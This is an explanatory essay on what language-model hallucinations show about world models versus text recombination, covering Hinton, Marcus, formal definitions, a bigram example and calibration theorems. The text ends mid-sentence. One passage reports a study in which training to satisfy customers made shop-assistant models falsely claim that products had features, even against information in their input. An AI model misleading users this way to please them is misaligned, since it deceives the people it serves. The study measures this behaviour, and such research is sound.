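# Do hallucinations show that language models have an incomplete world model, or that they repeat and recombine text?

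## What is in dispute when a language model makes something up

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by predicting what comes next. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a procedure compares the model's predictions with the actual next token throughout an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights each time to make that token a little more probable.

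A model that has been through only this stage is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers then put it through post-training, which adjusts it further to make an assistant that answers questions and sometimes declines to. Whatever the finished model can state about the world without help comes from its weights, not from a table of facts, and researchers call this its parametric memory. Many products also search for documents when a user asks a question and give them to the model with the question, so that its answer can draw on them too.

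A hallucination is a fluent statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in the model's input or in reality. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model at the time, for a particular person's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A hallucination is a fabrication when the model invents a whole thing, such as a book or a court case, rather than getting a detail of a real one wrong.

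The word "hallucination" has had other senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true, and the sense of plain factual error came later. These senses can conflict. For example, a user might give a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and ask where Holmes lives. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the reply is a hallucination in the summarisation sense because the passage does not support it, though someone testing general knowledge would mark it correct.

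### Hinton, Marcus and the chicken

Geoffrey Hinton and Gary Marcus are two well-known figures in the dispute over what these errors mean. Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, which include language models. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised neural networks for three decades. In October 2023 Hinton gave a public lecture in Toronto, partly about whether language models understand what they are doing, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. A clip that apparently comes from this lecture spread online in February 2024.

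In the clip, Hinton says that hallucinations are really confabulations, the sincere but false memories with which people fill gaps in what they remember, and that people produce them all the time. His favourite example is Marcus, who he says believes that neural networks "just pastiche together text they read on the web". Hinton says they cannot be doing that because "they're not storing any text. They're storing these weights." In his view, Marcus was himself confabulating when he made up an account of how the networks work.

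Marcus replied at once in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. The transcription of Hinton's remarks printed there omits the words "just pastiche together text", which describe what Hinton was denying. Marcus first addressed the comparison with people. He wrote that humans err but seldom invent things outright, whereas ChatGPT had stated with complete confidence, and falsely, that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. An illustrator named Gary Oswalt worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and Marcus guessed that the model had combined scraps of text about Oswalt with scraps about Gary Marcus. A model that had only learned that short author biographies often mention a pet would also have invented one, though perhaps not a chicken.

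In the reply, Marcus also makes a more general point from cognitive psychology, that many different mechanisms can produce the same error. He argues against Hinton that even if a model's falsehoods look like human confabulations, they may not arise in the same way. That is correct, but it applies equally to Marcus's own diagnosis, because an error that looks like scrambled text need not come from scrambling text.

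Marcus and Hinton disagree less about storage than the tone of their exchange suggests. Marcus wrote that neural networks do not literally store their training texts, and that "pastiche" was only an analogy. In his account, they break those texts into many small pieces, spread across the network, and reconstruct text from them, sometimes so exactly that the result amounts to memorisation. His evidence was a set of passages from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word from a short prompt. In May 2024, his *Partial Regurgitation and how LLMs really work* called Hinton "partly right, partly wrong" and added that a model can also regurgitate a source in light paraphrase, as when Google's AI passed on a Reddit joke about putting glue in pizza sauce.

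So both hold that a model reconstructs its answers. Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, says that true and false outputs come from the same process of working out which words are likely in a context, and that this process would produce some errors even with perfect training data. The disagreement is about whether the weights a model reconstructs from contain knowledge of things or knowledge of how people string words together when they write about things.

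Hinton's premise, that a model stores weights and no text, does not decide between these. It shows that the model does not literally cut and paste, but not that the weights represent anything beyond the text. A compressed music file also contains only numbers, from which a player rebuilds the sound, and nobody would say the file understands the song. Marcus calls the contrast between pasting text and storing weights something between a false dichotomy and misdirection. He seems right that the dichotomy is false, though misdirection is harder to establish.

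### From reconstruction to a world model

One claim is that a language model reconstructs its answers from its weights rather than retrieving them from a store. A stronger claim is that it reconstructs them from a world model, an internal representation of things and their relations that it uses to work out answers, including answers to questions it has not seen before. If the stronger claim is true, a hallucination shows where that representation is missing information or wrong.

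In a June 2025 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton argued that models understand language and do not merely regurgitate it, as the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* reports. In January 2026 he told an audience in Hobart that they understand what they produce "pretty much the same way we do", according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton: AI and Our Future* (2026). His argument starts from how the networks learn. To predict the next word, a network converts each word into thousands of numerical features and learns how the features of different words should interact, so that a vague word takes on a sharper meaning from its neighbours. All of the network's knowledge is in those conversions and interactions. It has far fewer connections than it would need to record everything separately, so it has to find structure that different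 subjects share.

Hinton gives the example of asking GPT-4, which had no access to the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. The model answered that both are chain reactions, running at very different speeds and energies. The answer is good, but it would be better evidence if someone had checked that the training text contained no such comparison.

Confabulation plays a smaller part in Hinton's case that models understand than one might expect. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton: Living with Alien Beings* (2026), he cited John Dean's sincere but inaccurate Watergate testimony at Queen's University to answer people who think hallucination sets models apart from humans. This removes a reason for denying that models understand, but the positive case still rests on features and compression. Even a perfect likeness to people would not settle much, because people do not always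 consult a model of the world either. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this point against Hinton in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023). He largely accepted Hinton's picture of chatbots but thought his picture of human thinking was wrong, since people often answer by shallow association, completing a familiar pattern, and only sometimes by logical reasoning. A model could therefore make the same errors as humans by association alone.

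Others have tied the errors more directly to the stronger claim. In *It HAS to hallucinate*, Mishra (2024) wrote that language models form higher-order conceptual abstractions and therefore will "by necessity, hallucinate". In support, he cited a theory by Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind that large models combine skills in ways their training text is unlikely to contain. Mishra's argument is that abstraction leads to hallucination because a system that keeps the general pattern will lose particulars. It doesn't follow that a system that hallucinates has formed abstractions, since a system without them can also produce falsehoods.

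The boldest statement in print comes from Liu and colleagues, whose subtitle is "It's The World Model, Stupid!" and who define hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that shows in the output. Their definition works like this. Fix a reference world W, meaning whatever counts as the truth for the task, such as a source document, the official Nobel records or the current state of a web page. Specify how much of W the model can see. Fix a policy P for settling conflicts, for instance that retrieved documents override parametric memory. Given an input x, every factual claim c then has a status T(x, c), which is true, false or unknown. Write C(y) for the set of claims in an output y. Then

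y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y).

Suppose a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers that Haruki Murakami won it for novels about alienation. The reference world is the Nobel record, which the model cannot see. Murakami does write about alienation, but Jon Fosse won the prize, and that one false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination. The definition also separates hallucination from other faults in agents, which are models that take actions. An agent hallucinates if it tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has none. If it correctly identifies the buttons on the page but presses the wrong one, it has made a planning error.

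The formula compares claims with a reference world and doesn't refer to anything inside the language model. By this definition, a program that only output stored sentences would hallucinate whenever one of them was false. The word "internal" appears only in Liu and colleagues' interpretation of the result. This may not matter for their stated purpose, which is to make tests of hallucination comparable, and Feng (2026) has since built a benchmark framework called HalluWorld on the same idea of an explicit reference world. But the definition is not evidence that language models have a world model, because describing errors as inaccuracies in a world model assumes that one exists.

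### Marcus's case against a world model

Marcus concludes from the same errors that language models have no world model. He makes the argument most fully in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), which defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. An ant has one because it keeps track of its position and can walk straight home. A video game has one in its maps and inventories, and a database of people's addresses also qualifies. Marcus argues that language models have none, and that nobody can point to the place where one stores information about a given person or to the procedure that updates it. Instead, he says, they have bits of text which they reconstruct with an element of chance, "and that is why they hallucinate". Web search partly works around the problem.

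In one case, an AI-written biography described the comedian Harry Shearer as a British actor. Shearer comes from Los Angeles, as the first screen of his Wikipedia page states, and the models had surely trained on that page. A month earlier, Marcus's *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* had explained how such an error might happen. The output resembles a form with blanks: a person is a [nationality] [profession] known for [work]. Many entertainers are British, so words for entertainers often occur near the word "British", and the model fills the blank with it. Models invent references in the same way, getting the format right but making up the titles and page numbers.

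Chess is the better example because the argument predicts when the errors should come. After White's first move only 20 positions are possible, and games in the training text cover the common openings many times. By the middle of the game billions of positions are possible, and imitation no longer helps. Marcus reports that language models start to make illegal moves at this stage. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen may not jump over a knight, but then made one do so in a game. The French computer scientist Mathieu Acher forced o3, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, into illegal moves after as few as four moves.

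This is good evidence that these models did not keep a reliable record of the board. The evidence is weaker for the essay's much stronger conclusion that language models never induce proper models "of anything". A model with a partial representation of the board, one that degrades as the game departs from familiar positions, would also play sound openings and then make illegal moves. Marcus also grants an exception, a network trained on the board game Othello in which researchers found what looked like a working model of the board. The complaint that nobody can point to a data structure concerns the form in which a model holds knowledge. Hinton's features and interactions would not look like a database even if they represented the world very well.

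Marcus and Hinton are partly talking about different things. Marcus's definition of a world model includes an address book but excludes a vague, shifting but useful grasp of how cities relate to countries. For Hinton's purposes, understanding consists of that vague grasp, and an address book has no understanding.

Neither Hinton nor Marcus has changed his position much since. In lectures in January 2026, Hinton repeated that models store no sentences and that human memory is reconstruction too. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus wrote that the old problems lingered and that Acher had quickly confirmed this for chess. In March 2026 he extended the complaint to images in an essay on the "mirage" of visual understanding, which *A.I.'s Mirage Reasoning* (Simanaitis, 2026) reports as another form of hallucination. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026),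 a blog post from July 2026, presents Claude's summary of results from a chess test called ChessBench. Leading models still sometimes made illegal moves in the test. Occasional illegal moves, though, are what one would expect from an incomplete model of the board.

### Four accounts of the same error

Behind the quarrel stand four accounts of where a model's statements come from.

On the lookup account, a model finds and returns stored facts or passages, and an error is a failed or mistaken search. Hinton and Marcus both reject this as a literal description, and Marcus's complaint about models is that they contain no database. But some still suspect that a model could work this way. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a model that learned to write correct programs for a virtual robot more than 90% of the time, and notes that it might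 still have been a huge lookup table.

According to the recombination account, a language model joins pieces of training text, or strongly associated words, without representing what they describe. Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) gave this account its best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot", meaning a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes this description in order to criticise it. Marcus's idea of pastiche is also a recombination account.

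According to the compression account, a model's weights store a lossy summary of the training text, much as a small image file stores a blurred photograph, and the model fills the gaps with what is typical. The economist Brad DeLong takes this as a reason for pessimism. After a chatbot made up a second volume of a fantasy series, including its plot, he described such systems as "compressed correlation engines, not minds" in *Please* (DeLong, 2026).

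The world-model account is the stronger claim from above. It holds that a model infers its outputs from an internal representation of the world, and that errors appear where that representation is missing or wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander describes hallucinations as guesses, which is consistent with this account. He compares the model to a schoolchild who answers a multiple-choice question without knowing the answer because a guess might earn points, unlike a blank. But guessing doesn't require a world model, since one can also guess from a blurred summary or from a feeling that "C" is usually right.

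The accounts lead to different expectations about errors:

| Account | When the model should err | What the errors should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | The fact is absent from the store, or the question matches the wrong entry | A complete fact about something else, or the same wrong answer every time |
| Recombination | Strong word associations point away from the truth, even where the training text states the truth often | Recognisable fragments of sources; parts that do not fit together; answers that change with the wording |
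| Compression | The fact is rare in the training text, or has no pattern to it | The right type of thing with a commonplace value, such as a large city for a birthplace |
| World model | The model lacks the relevant part of the picture or has it wrong, or nothing else it knows implies the fact | Errors that agree with each other across related questions and shift sensibly when the question supplies new information |

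Several of these accounts can be true at once. The compression account describes how the weights hold information, but leaves open whether the summary is organised around words or around the things they describe. DeLong's correlation engine and Hinton's analogy-finder are both compressors. One model can also produce different answers in different ways. It may reproduce a much-repeated newspaper article nearly whole, which is effectively lookup, but it must produce the answer to a new question some other way. However, a single answer cannot depend both on word associations alone and on a representation of the thing described.

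One solid counterexample would refute the claim that models never represent what they describe and prove that they sometimes do. The more interesting disagreement is over how much of a model's output depends on such representations, and for which subjects. A model might also represent a fact correctly and still give a wrong answer, a possibility that none of the four accounts covers. In a footnote, Marcus mentions work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argue that models can encode simple propositions faithfully and then fail to decode them faithfully.

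The three wrong birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 count against one of the four, a mistaken entry in a store, because such an entry should come back the same each time and these answers differed. They are little help with the other three, because a birthday is an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from understanding a person's life. A model with an excellent world model and a model with none would both have to guess a date, unless they declined to answer.

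Shearer's nationality is more instructive because other facts bear on it. Word association can explain "British", as Marcus shows. On the compression view, the model lost the particular fact and filled in a nationality common among entertainers. On the world-model view, the model could reasonably have inferred "British" from Shearer's most famous film role, the bassist of a fictional English rock band. All three explanations fit the word, but they predict different answers to further questions, such as where Shearer was born or what his native accent is. If the model has inferred that Shearer is British, it should name a British town as his birthplace, whereas if it is only following associations, it may well name Los Angeles just after calling him British. Marcus writes that ChatGPT may call Shearer British one day and American the next, depending on small details of context. That instability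 counts somewhat in favour of word association, although a model with a picture of Shearer that left his nationality uncertain would also vary its answers.

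## What an error can show about the process behind it

People who take hallucinations as a sign of a world model often rely, more or less openly, on an argument like this one:

1. A pure lookup system returns what is in its store, or returns nothing.
2. Language models produce fluent falsehoods that appear nowhere in their training text.
3. So language models are not pure lookup systems.
4. So language models work out their answers from a model of the world.

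Hinton bases his positive case on how networks learn features, but his remark that models store weights and no text is easy to mistake for this argument.

The second premise has to specify that the false sentence appears nowhere in the training text, because that rules out lookup. A false answer alone doesn't, since a lookup system can state any falsehood in its store or return a true entry in answer to the wrong question. This condition is hard to check for a real model because the training text is enormous, but if we assume it is met, step 3 follows. Step 4 needs the further premise that any system that doesn't look up its answers must be modelling the world, and a very small counterexample shows that this premise is false.

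### A word-pair model that hallucinates

Imagine a training text that consists of four sentences about two invented people:

- Ada was born in Lisbon.
- Ada works in Oslo.
- Tomas was born in Quito.
- Tomas works in Oslo.

A word-pair model, which researchers call a bigram model, chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. To train it, one counts. The word "in" occurs four times, followed twice by "Oslo", once by "Lisbon" and once by "Quito", so after "in" the model gives those cities probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The whole model fits in a small table:

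| Previous word | Next word, with its probability |
|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | Ada 1/2, Tomas 1/2 |
| Ada | was 1/2, works 1/2 |
| Tomas | was 1/2, works 1/2 |
| was | born 1 |
| born | in 1 |
| works | in 1 |
| in | Oslo 1/2, Lisbon 1/4, Quito 1/4 |

Now ask it to complete "Ada was born in". It gets the answer wrong three times out of four, and its likeliest answer is Oslo. If it writes whole sentences from scratch, the probability of each sentence is the product of the steps:

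P(Ada was born in Oslo) = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/8

P(Ada was born in Lisbon) = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/16

The falsehood is twice as probable as the truth, though only the truth appears in the training text. Of the twelve different sentences the model can write, four are in the training text. The other eight are all false and have a combined probability of 5/8. All twelve are grammatical and have the name of a real city where a city name belongs.

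This model stores no sentences, only the numbers in the table, so Hinton's remark about weights is true of it. It has no world model. The probabilities it uses to pick a city don't depend on anything about Ada, and would be the same for Tomas, or after "works in". It would most often give Oslo as anyone's birthplace. But because Ada does work in Oslo, someone who saw only the output might well think the program had information about her and had confused her workplace with her birthplace.

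Unlike a word-pair table, a large language model takes thousands of earlier words into account, and its internal processing could be far more complex. But the fact that it hallucinates is not itself evidence that it has a world model.

The opposite argument, that failures show the absence of a world model, has the same kind of gap. Scott Alexander retried six questions that OpenAI's GPT-3 had once failed and found that a newer version answered four correctly. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", remained. He offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find many failures in physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting full access to GPT-4.

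An error doesn't prove that a system lacks a world model. A satnav with an old map has an explicit model of the roads, but it will still send a driver to a bridge that no longer exists. Someone testing any imperfect system for a day will almost certainly find some failures, so Marcus could have won the bet whether or not GPT-4 had a world model. Davis made the better point that Alexander had retried only questions the old version got wrong, so he could find where the new version had improved but not where it had got worse. A collection of errors that someone went looking for is similarly biased, because it omits the questions that the model got right.

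### Comparing how well two accounts predict an error

An error favours one account over another only to the degree that the first account makes the error more probable. Bayes' theorem states this exactly. For two accounts A and B and an error E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

The left side is the odds between the accounts after someone sees the error, and the first ratio on the right is the odds before. The last ratio is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, even a striking error doesn't change the odds.

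The biography that called Harry Shearer British can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. Suppose a model working by word association would write "British" with probability 0.2, and a model inferring from an incomplete picture of Shearer would do so with the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the error is no evidence about which kind of model wrote the biography.

Next, someone opens a fresh conversation and asks where Shearer was born. Suppose a model with a mistaken picture of Shearer would name a British town with probability 0.8 and Los Angeles with probability 0.1, while a model that works by association would name a British town with probability 0.2 and Los Angeles with probability 0.6. The answer "Los Angeles" then favours association by 0.6/0.1, or 6 to 1, and a British town favours the world model by 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. After hearing "Los Angeles", a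 person who began with even odds should be about 86% confident in association, but one who began at 10 to 1 for the world model should still lean towards it, at 10 to 6.

The fresh conversation is important because, in the old one, the word "British" is already part of the text the model is continuing, and association alone would pull its answer towards London. Falsehoods that agree with each other are therefore weak evidence of a world model if they come from a single chat.

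The figure of 0.8 is also open to challenge, because it assumes that the model has a settled false picture of Shearer rather than one that leaves his nationality open. "An incomplete world model" can describe a huge number of possible systems, each with different gaps, so anyone can explain an error afterwards by placing a gap where the error is. But the probability that this account gives to a particular error is an average over all the places where the gaps might have been, and that average is usually low. Defenders of recombination have the same problem, because enough text will contain some association that could lead to almost any wrong answer, including the one about pet chickens. Either side would make a much stronger case by predicting where the errors will occur.

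Some errors are still informative. Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when the cow would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step", a phrase then popular for getting better answers. GPT-3 wrote that someone must bury the cow, that a new cow must then be born, which takes nine months, and that the cow would therefore be alive again in nine months at the earliest. This answer is much more likely to come from a system that followed associations between cows, birth and nine months than from one that represented death as permanent and used that representation. It is therefore strong evidence against GPT-3 having used any understanding of death here. It has no bearing on what GPT-3 represented about cities, and little on what much later models represent about death.

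### "Goed" and the rules of grammar

Psychologists have made a similar argument about children's grammar. Children learning English say "goed" and "bringed", which they have rarely if ever heard from adults. In 1958 the psycholinguist Jean Berko told children about a man who knows how to "rick", a verb she had made up, and asked what he did yesterday. Children answered "ricked". They could not have memorised this past tense, and many psychologists concluded that children must have a mental rule for adding "-ed". As in the argument about language models, these psychologists went straight from ruling out memorisation to one particular explanation.

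Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, offered another alternative, which became widely known through the 1986 book version. They built a small neural network with one set of units for the sound of a verb's stem and another for the sound of its past tense. Each unit stood for features of three neighbouring sounds. Training adjusted the connections between the two sets, and no unit or connection corresponded to a verb, an ending or a rule. The network still formed the past tense of many verbs that were not in its training data. Like a child, it first produced correct past tenses for irregular verbs, then errors such as "bringed", and later the correct forms again. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule but comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, without the rule being stored in the wax.

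After this, "goed" was poor evidence for explicit rules, because a system without any would produce it too. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), replied by looking at the network's other errors. Rumelhart and McClelland had tested the trained network on 72 new regular verbs, and on 24 of them it leaned strongly towards a wrong response or gave none. It gave no response for "jump" and "pump", and it produced "squakt" for "squat", "typeded" for "type" and "membled" for "mail". Pinker and Prince argued that the network could not represent "any stem whatever". In their view, all its knowledge concerned particular sounds, so it could fail on a verb whose sounds differed too much from those in training, while a person who has the rule can add "-ed" to any verb.

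"Membled" has a high likelihood ratio and "goed" does not. Pinker and Prince themselves noted that for some patterns in children's speech, such as the order in which children learn different kinds of irregular verbs, the network's explanation was indistinguishable from that of rule-based theories. In a later letter, they added that they had never claimed such networks could not learn the past tense in principle. They wanted to know which theory was true of people, and said that only examining what people learn and how could show this.

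Gary Marcus joined the debate as Pinker's student. In 1992 he, Pinker and others reported that children made these errors in a median of only 2.5% of irregular past-tense forms, at a roughly constant rate from late in age two into the school years. Rumelhart and McClelland had proposed that the errors come from a rise in the number or proportion of regular verbs a child hears, but the counts did not support this. This was a fairer test than citing "goed", because the two theories differed over when the errors should occur.

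"Membled" turned out to be evidence against one network rather than against networks in general. Daugherty and Seidenberg (1992), in *Rules or Connections?*, described a later network that generalised well to new verbs. This network also showed word-frequency effects that Pinker had taken as evidence for a rule, as well as other effects that rule-based accounts do not predict. The original chapter stimulated what Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) call "a prodigious amount of research" on other languages and other kinds of network. Researchers were still arguing about the chapter decades later, so "goed" had not settled the question by itself.

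### Copied errors

In other fields, people routinely infer a process from an error, and they are often right. For example, when two handwritten copies of an ancient text share a mistake that two scribes would be unlikely to make independently, editors conclude that one was copied from the other or that both descend from a common ancestor. The same meaningless word inserted in both copies would be strong evidence of this. A missing line between two occurrences of the same word would be weaker evidence, because two scribes could easily both skip it. Shared correct readings also show much less, because each scribe could have got them from the original by a separate route.

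Mapmakers have used this principle to catch copiers. In the 1930s the General Drafting Company put an invented town called Agloe on its map of New York State. If a rival's map also showed Agloe, that would be strong evidence of copying. A copier might reproduce the town nine times in ten, while an independent surveyor would invent the same name in the same spot perhaps once in a million, which gives a likelihood ratio of 900,000. Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map. But as the story goes, somebody had seen the name on the earlier map and opened an Agloe General Store there, so Rand McNally could answer that the place existed. A surveyor could now have found Agloe without copying, which made the likelihood ratio much smaller.

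A language model's false statement is good evidence of copying if it matches a falsehood in a text the model had access to and is so arbitrary that the two are unlikely to have arisen separately. The advice to put glue in pizza sauce meets this standard, because few people would come up with it independently. "Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature" does not, because it is a natural guess, and finding the same mistake on a web page would prove little. Several models giving the same false answer would also prove little if that answer is a natural guess. Even a clear case of copying explains only that one output, and the model may have produced its other answers differently.

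### Definitions that assume an answer

Some definitions of hallucination assume a particular mechanism. Liu and colleagues, for example, equate hallucination with inaccurate internal world modelling. Their formula classifies "Ada was born in Oslo" as a hallucination, even though the word-pair model has no internal world model that could be inaccurate.

They intend the definition to cover only errors of world modelling, not incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. But the formula does not separate the two, so a false answer of either kind counts as a hallucination. They also grant that a model "could have an excellent latent world model and still hallucinate", by overclaiming when it has only partial information, and that a model with a poor one could avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. I think both are possible,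 so a count of hallucinations does not measure how good a world model is.

The definition doesn't settle how errors change when someone changes the world or the part of it that the model can see, so this has to be tested. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested it with small tile-based game worlds, chess positions and records of command-line work. In the game worlds and chess, a program holds the true state, so it can mark the answers automatically. Before asking about a chess position, it normally plays 14 random legal moves from a real puzzle position, which makes the board less likely to match a game the model might remember.

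In the tile worlds, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4% of the questions about what was in plain view and 25.3% of those about cause and effect, such as what a fire or flood would do next. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 3.7% and 20.1%. These results could mean that the models represent the present state well but represent poorly how it changes. A defender of the recombination account could reply that a model can report what is in view just by copying from the prompt, but can't make predictions that way.

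Hallucination rates also depended on the format. When the models got the tile world as a drawing made of typed characters instead of a list of objects, the rate rose from 18.8% to 39.5% for GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, and from 1.1% to 3.1% for GPT-5.5. We would expect this if the models recombine text, but also if they simply read such drawings badly.

Pinker still holds a version of his old view. In June 2025 he told the biologist Richard Dawkins that language models produce "blends" of things that tend to occur together, because "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition". A proposition is what a sentence states, and it can be true or false. Mácha's *Language Without Propositions* (2026) develops the remark into an argument. It argues that to produce only truths, a system must represent truth, and therefore the propositions that are true. Language models represent tokens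 instead, so on this argument truth cannot constrain their output in the way that factual speech requires.

Mácha calls this argument conceptual, but it depends on an empirical premise about what is inside the models, and the evidence cited for that premise is mixed. In one experiment, after researchers edited a model to name Windhoek as the capital of Namibia, it became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. This suggests that the model did not store each fact separately. However, Mácha also reports that researchers have found patterns of internal activity associated with truth. He writes that simple propositions are "indeed represented", each spread over a vast number of vectors (the lists of numbers a model computes with).

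The complaint is then about format, since Mácha wants one vector for each proposition, independent of the rest. Researchers can test whether truth can constrain a model's output without that format by finding a representation of truth that lacks it, changing that representation and seeing whether the model's claims change. Hallucinations cannot settle the question, because a system that represented propositions could hallucinate too. Mácha grants that representing them is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding falsehood.

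Part of Mácha's case depends on how common the errors are. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that models may have something like beliefs, and points out that people also give many wrong answers. Mácha replies that language models produce too many falsehoods to be treated as having beliefs, because on Donald Davidson's theory of interpretation, one can treat a speaker as having beliefs only if most of them are true. But how many falsehoods a model produces depends heavily on the questions, as GPT-5.5's rates of 0.4% and 25.3% illustrate.

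In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that chatbots produce bullshit rather than lies or hallucinations, using Harry Frankfurt's sense of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to its own truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, explains that they separate "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which is not. For them, indifference can simply be the lack of any attitude towards the truth. On this view, a machine with no attitudes must produce soft bullshit even if every statement it makes is correct, so its errors are not needed to show this.

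Fisher proposes a testable definition, on which a model bullshits if it answers a factual question "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It told a story, set in the summer of 1992, that included photographers. A month later, it replied to the same request that no such incident was on record. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers. Perhaps it had, but OpenAI could also have trained it to decline such questions without checking their content, so inferring a process from a good answer takes as much care as inferring one from a bad answer.

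Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference into a number. They ask a model a multiple-choice question about a statement and take the probability it gives to "true" as its belief, p. They then record whether the model claims in an ordinary answer that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Over many statements, their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

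where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, or systematically reverse them, as a liar's would. An index near 1 means that the two have little to do with each other. A model that sincerely reports a mistaken belief gets a low score, so the index separates honest mistakes from indifference, which the false sentence alone cannot do.

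Liang and colleagues applied the index to small Llama models acting as shop assistants, before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying customers. The index rose by 0.285. This increase is hard to interpret because the "belief" is itself just another answer from the model, and the index also rises if a model starts saying yes at lower levels of belief. For example, if a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it says yes whenever its belief is above 0.5, its index is 0.13. Lowering that threshold to 0.1 raises the index to 0.48, although each claim still depends entirely on the belief.

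When the assistant had no information about the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. When its information stated that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the share of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. In those cases the assistant had the correct answer in its input, so a gap in its knowledge of the product cannot explain the false claims.

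## Mathematical reasons why learning from text produces falsehoods

The word-pair model wrote false sentences even though its training text was entirely true. That model is very crude, but several theorems show that much better learners must also produce falsehoods under certain conditions. Some cover facts missing from the training text, and others cover facts in the text that the learner has no room to store. These theorems matter to the dispute because an error that every learner would make is not evidence of what kind of learner made it.

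### Facts missing from the training text

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) considers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from rules or other facts. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, a systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, follows from a rule that a learner could infer from other examples.

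Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The theorem applies calibration to whole statements instead of single words. If a calibrated model generates each statement in a group with the same probability, those statements must appear in real text with that probability on average. Base models tend to be roughly calibrated after training, because a model that gave a group of statements too little probability would predict real text worse, and training would correct it.

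Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in future text will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A calibrated model must then assign about 20% of its probability for birthday statements to ones that are absent from that text. It has no way to distinguish the true ones, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The model could avoid them by producing only birthdays from its training text, but it would then assign zero probability to 20% of future birthday statements and would no longer be calibrated.

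Nobody can directly count the facts that a text leaves out. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate the chance that a new statement from the same source contains one of them. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the text, divided by the total number of statements. This fraction is called the singleton rate. Removing a random statement from the text removes its fact entirely only if that fact appeared exactly once. A new statement is in much the same position as the removed one, so the chance that it brings a new fact is about equal to the singleton rate.

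Take a training text with 1,000 birthday statements:

| Number of people | Statements about each | Statements in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 500 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, so about 0.2 × 364/365 = 19.9% of a calibrated model's birthday statements should be false. A model could memorise all 200 birthdays that appear once and still produce as many false ones, because the singletons only serve to estimate how much the text leaves out. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the hallucination rate of a well-calibrated model can therefore be estimated from simple statistics of its training data.

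The simplest form of Kalai and Vempala's bound holds for at least 99% of training sets of n documents:

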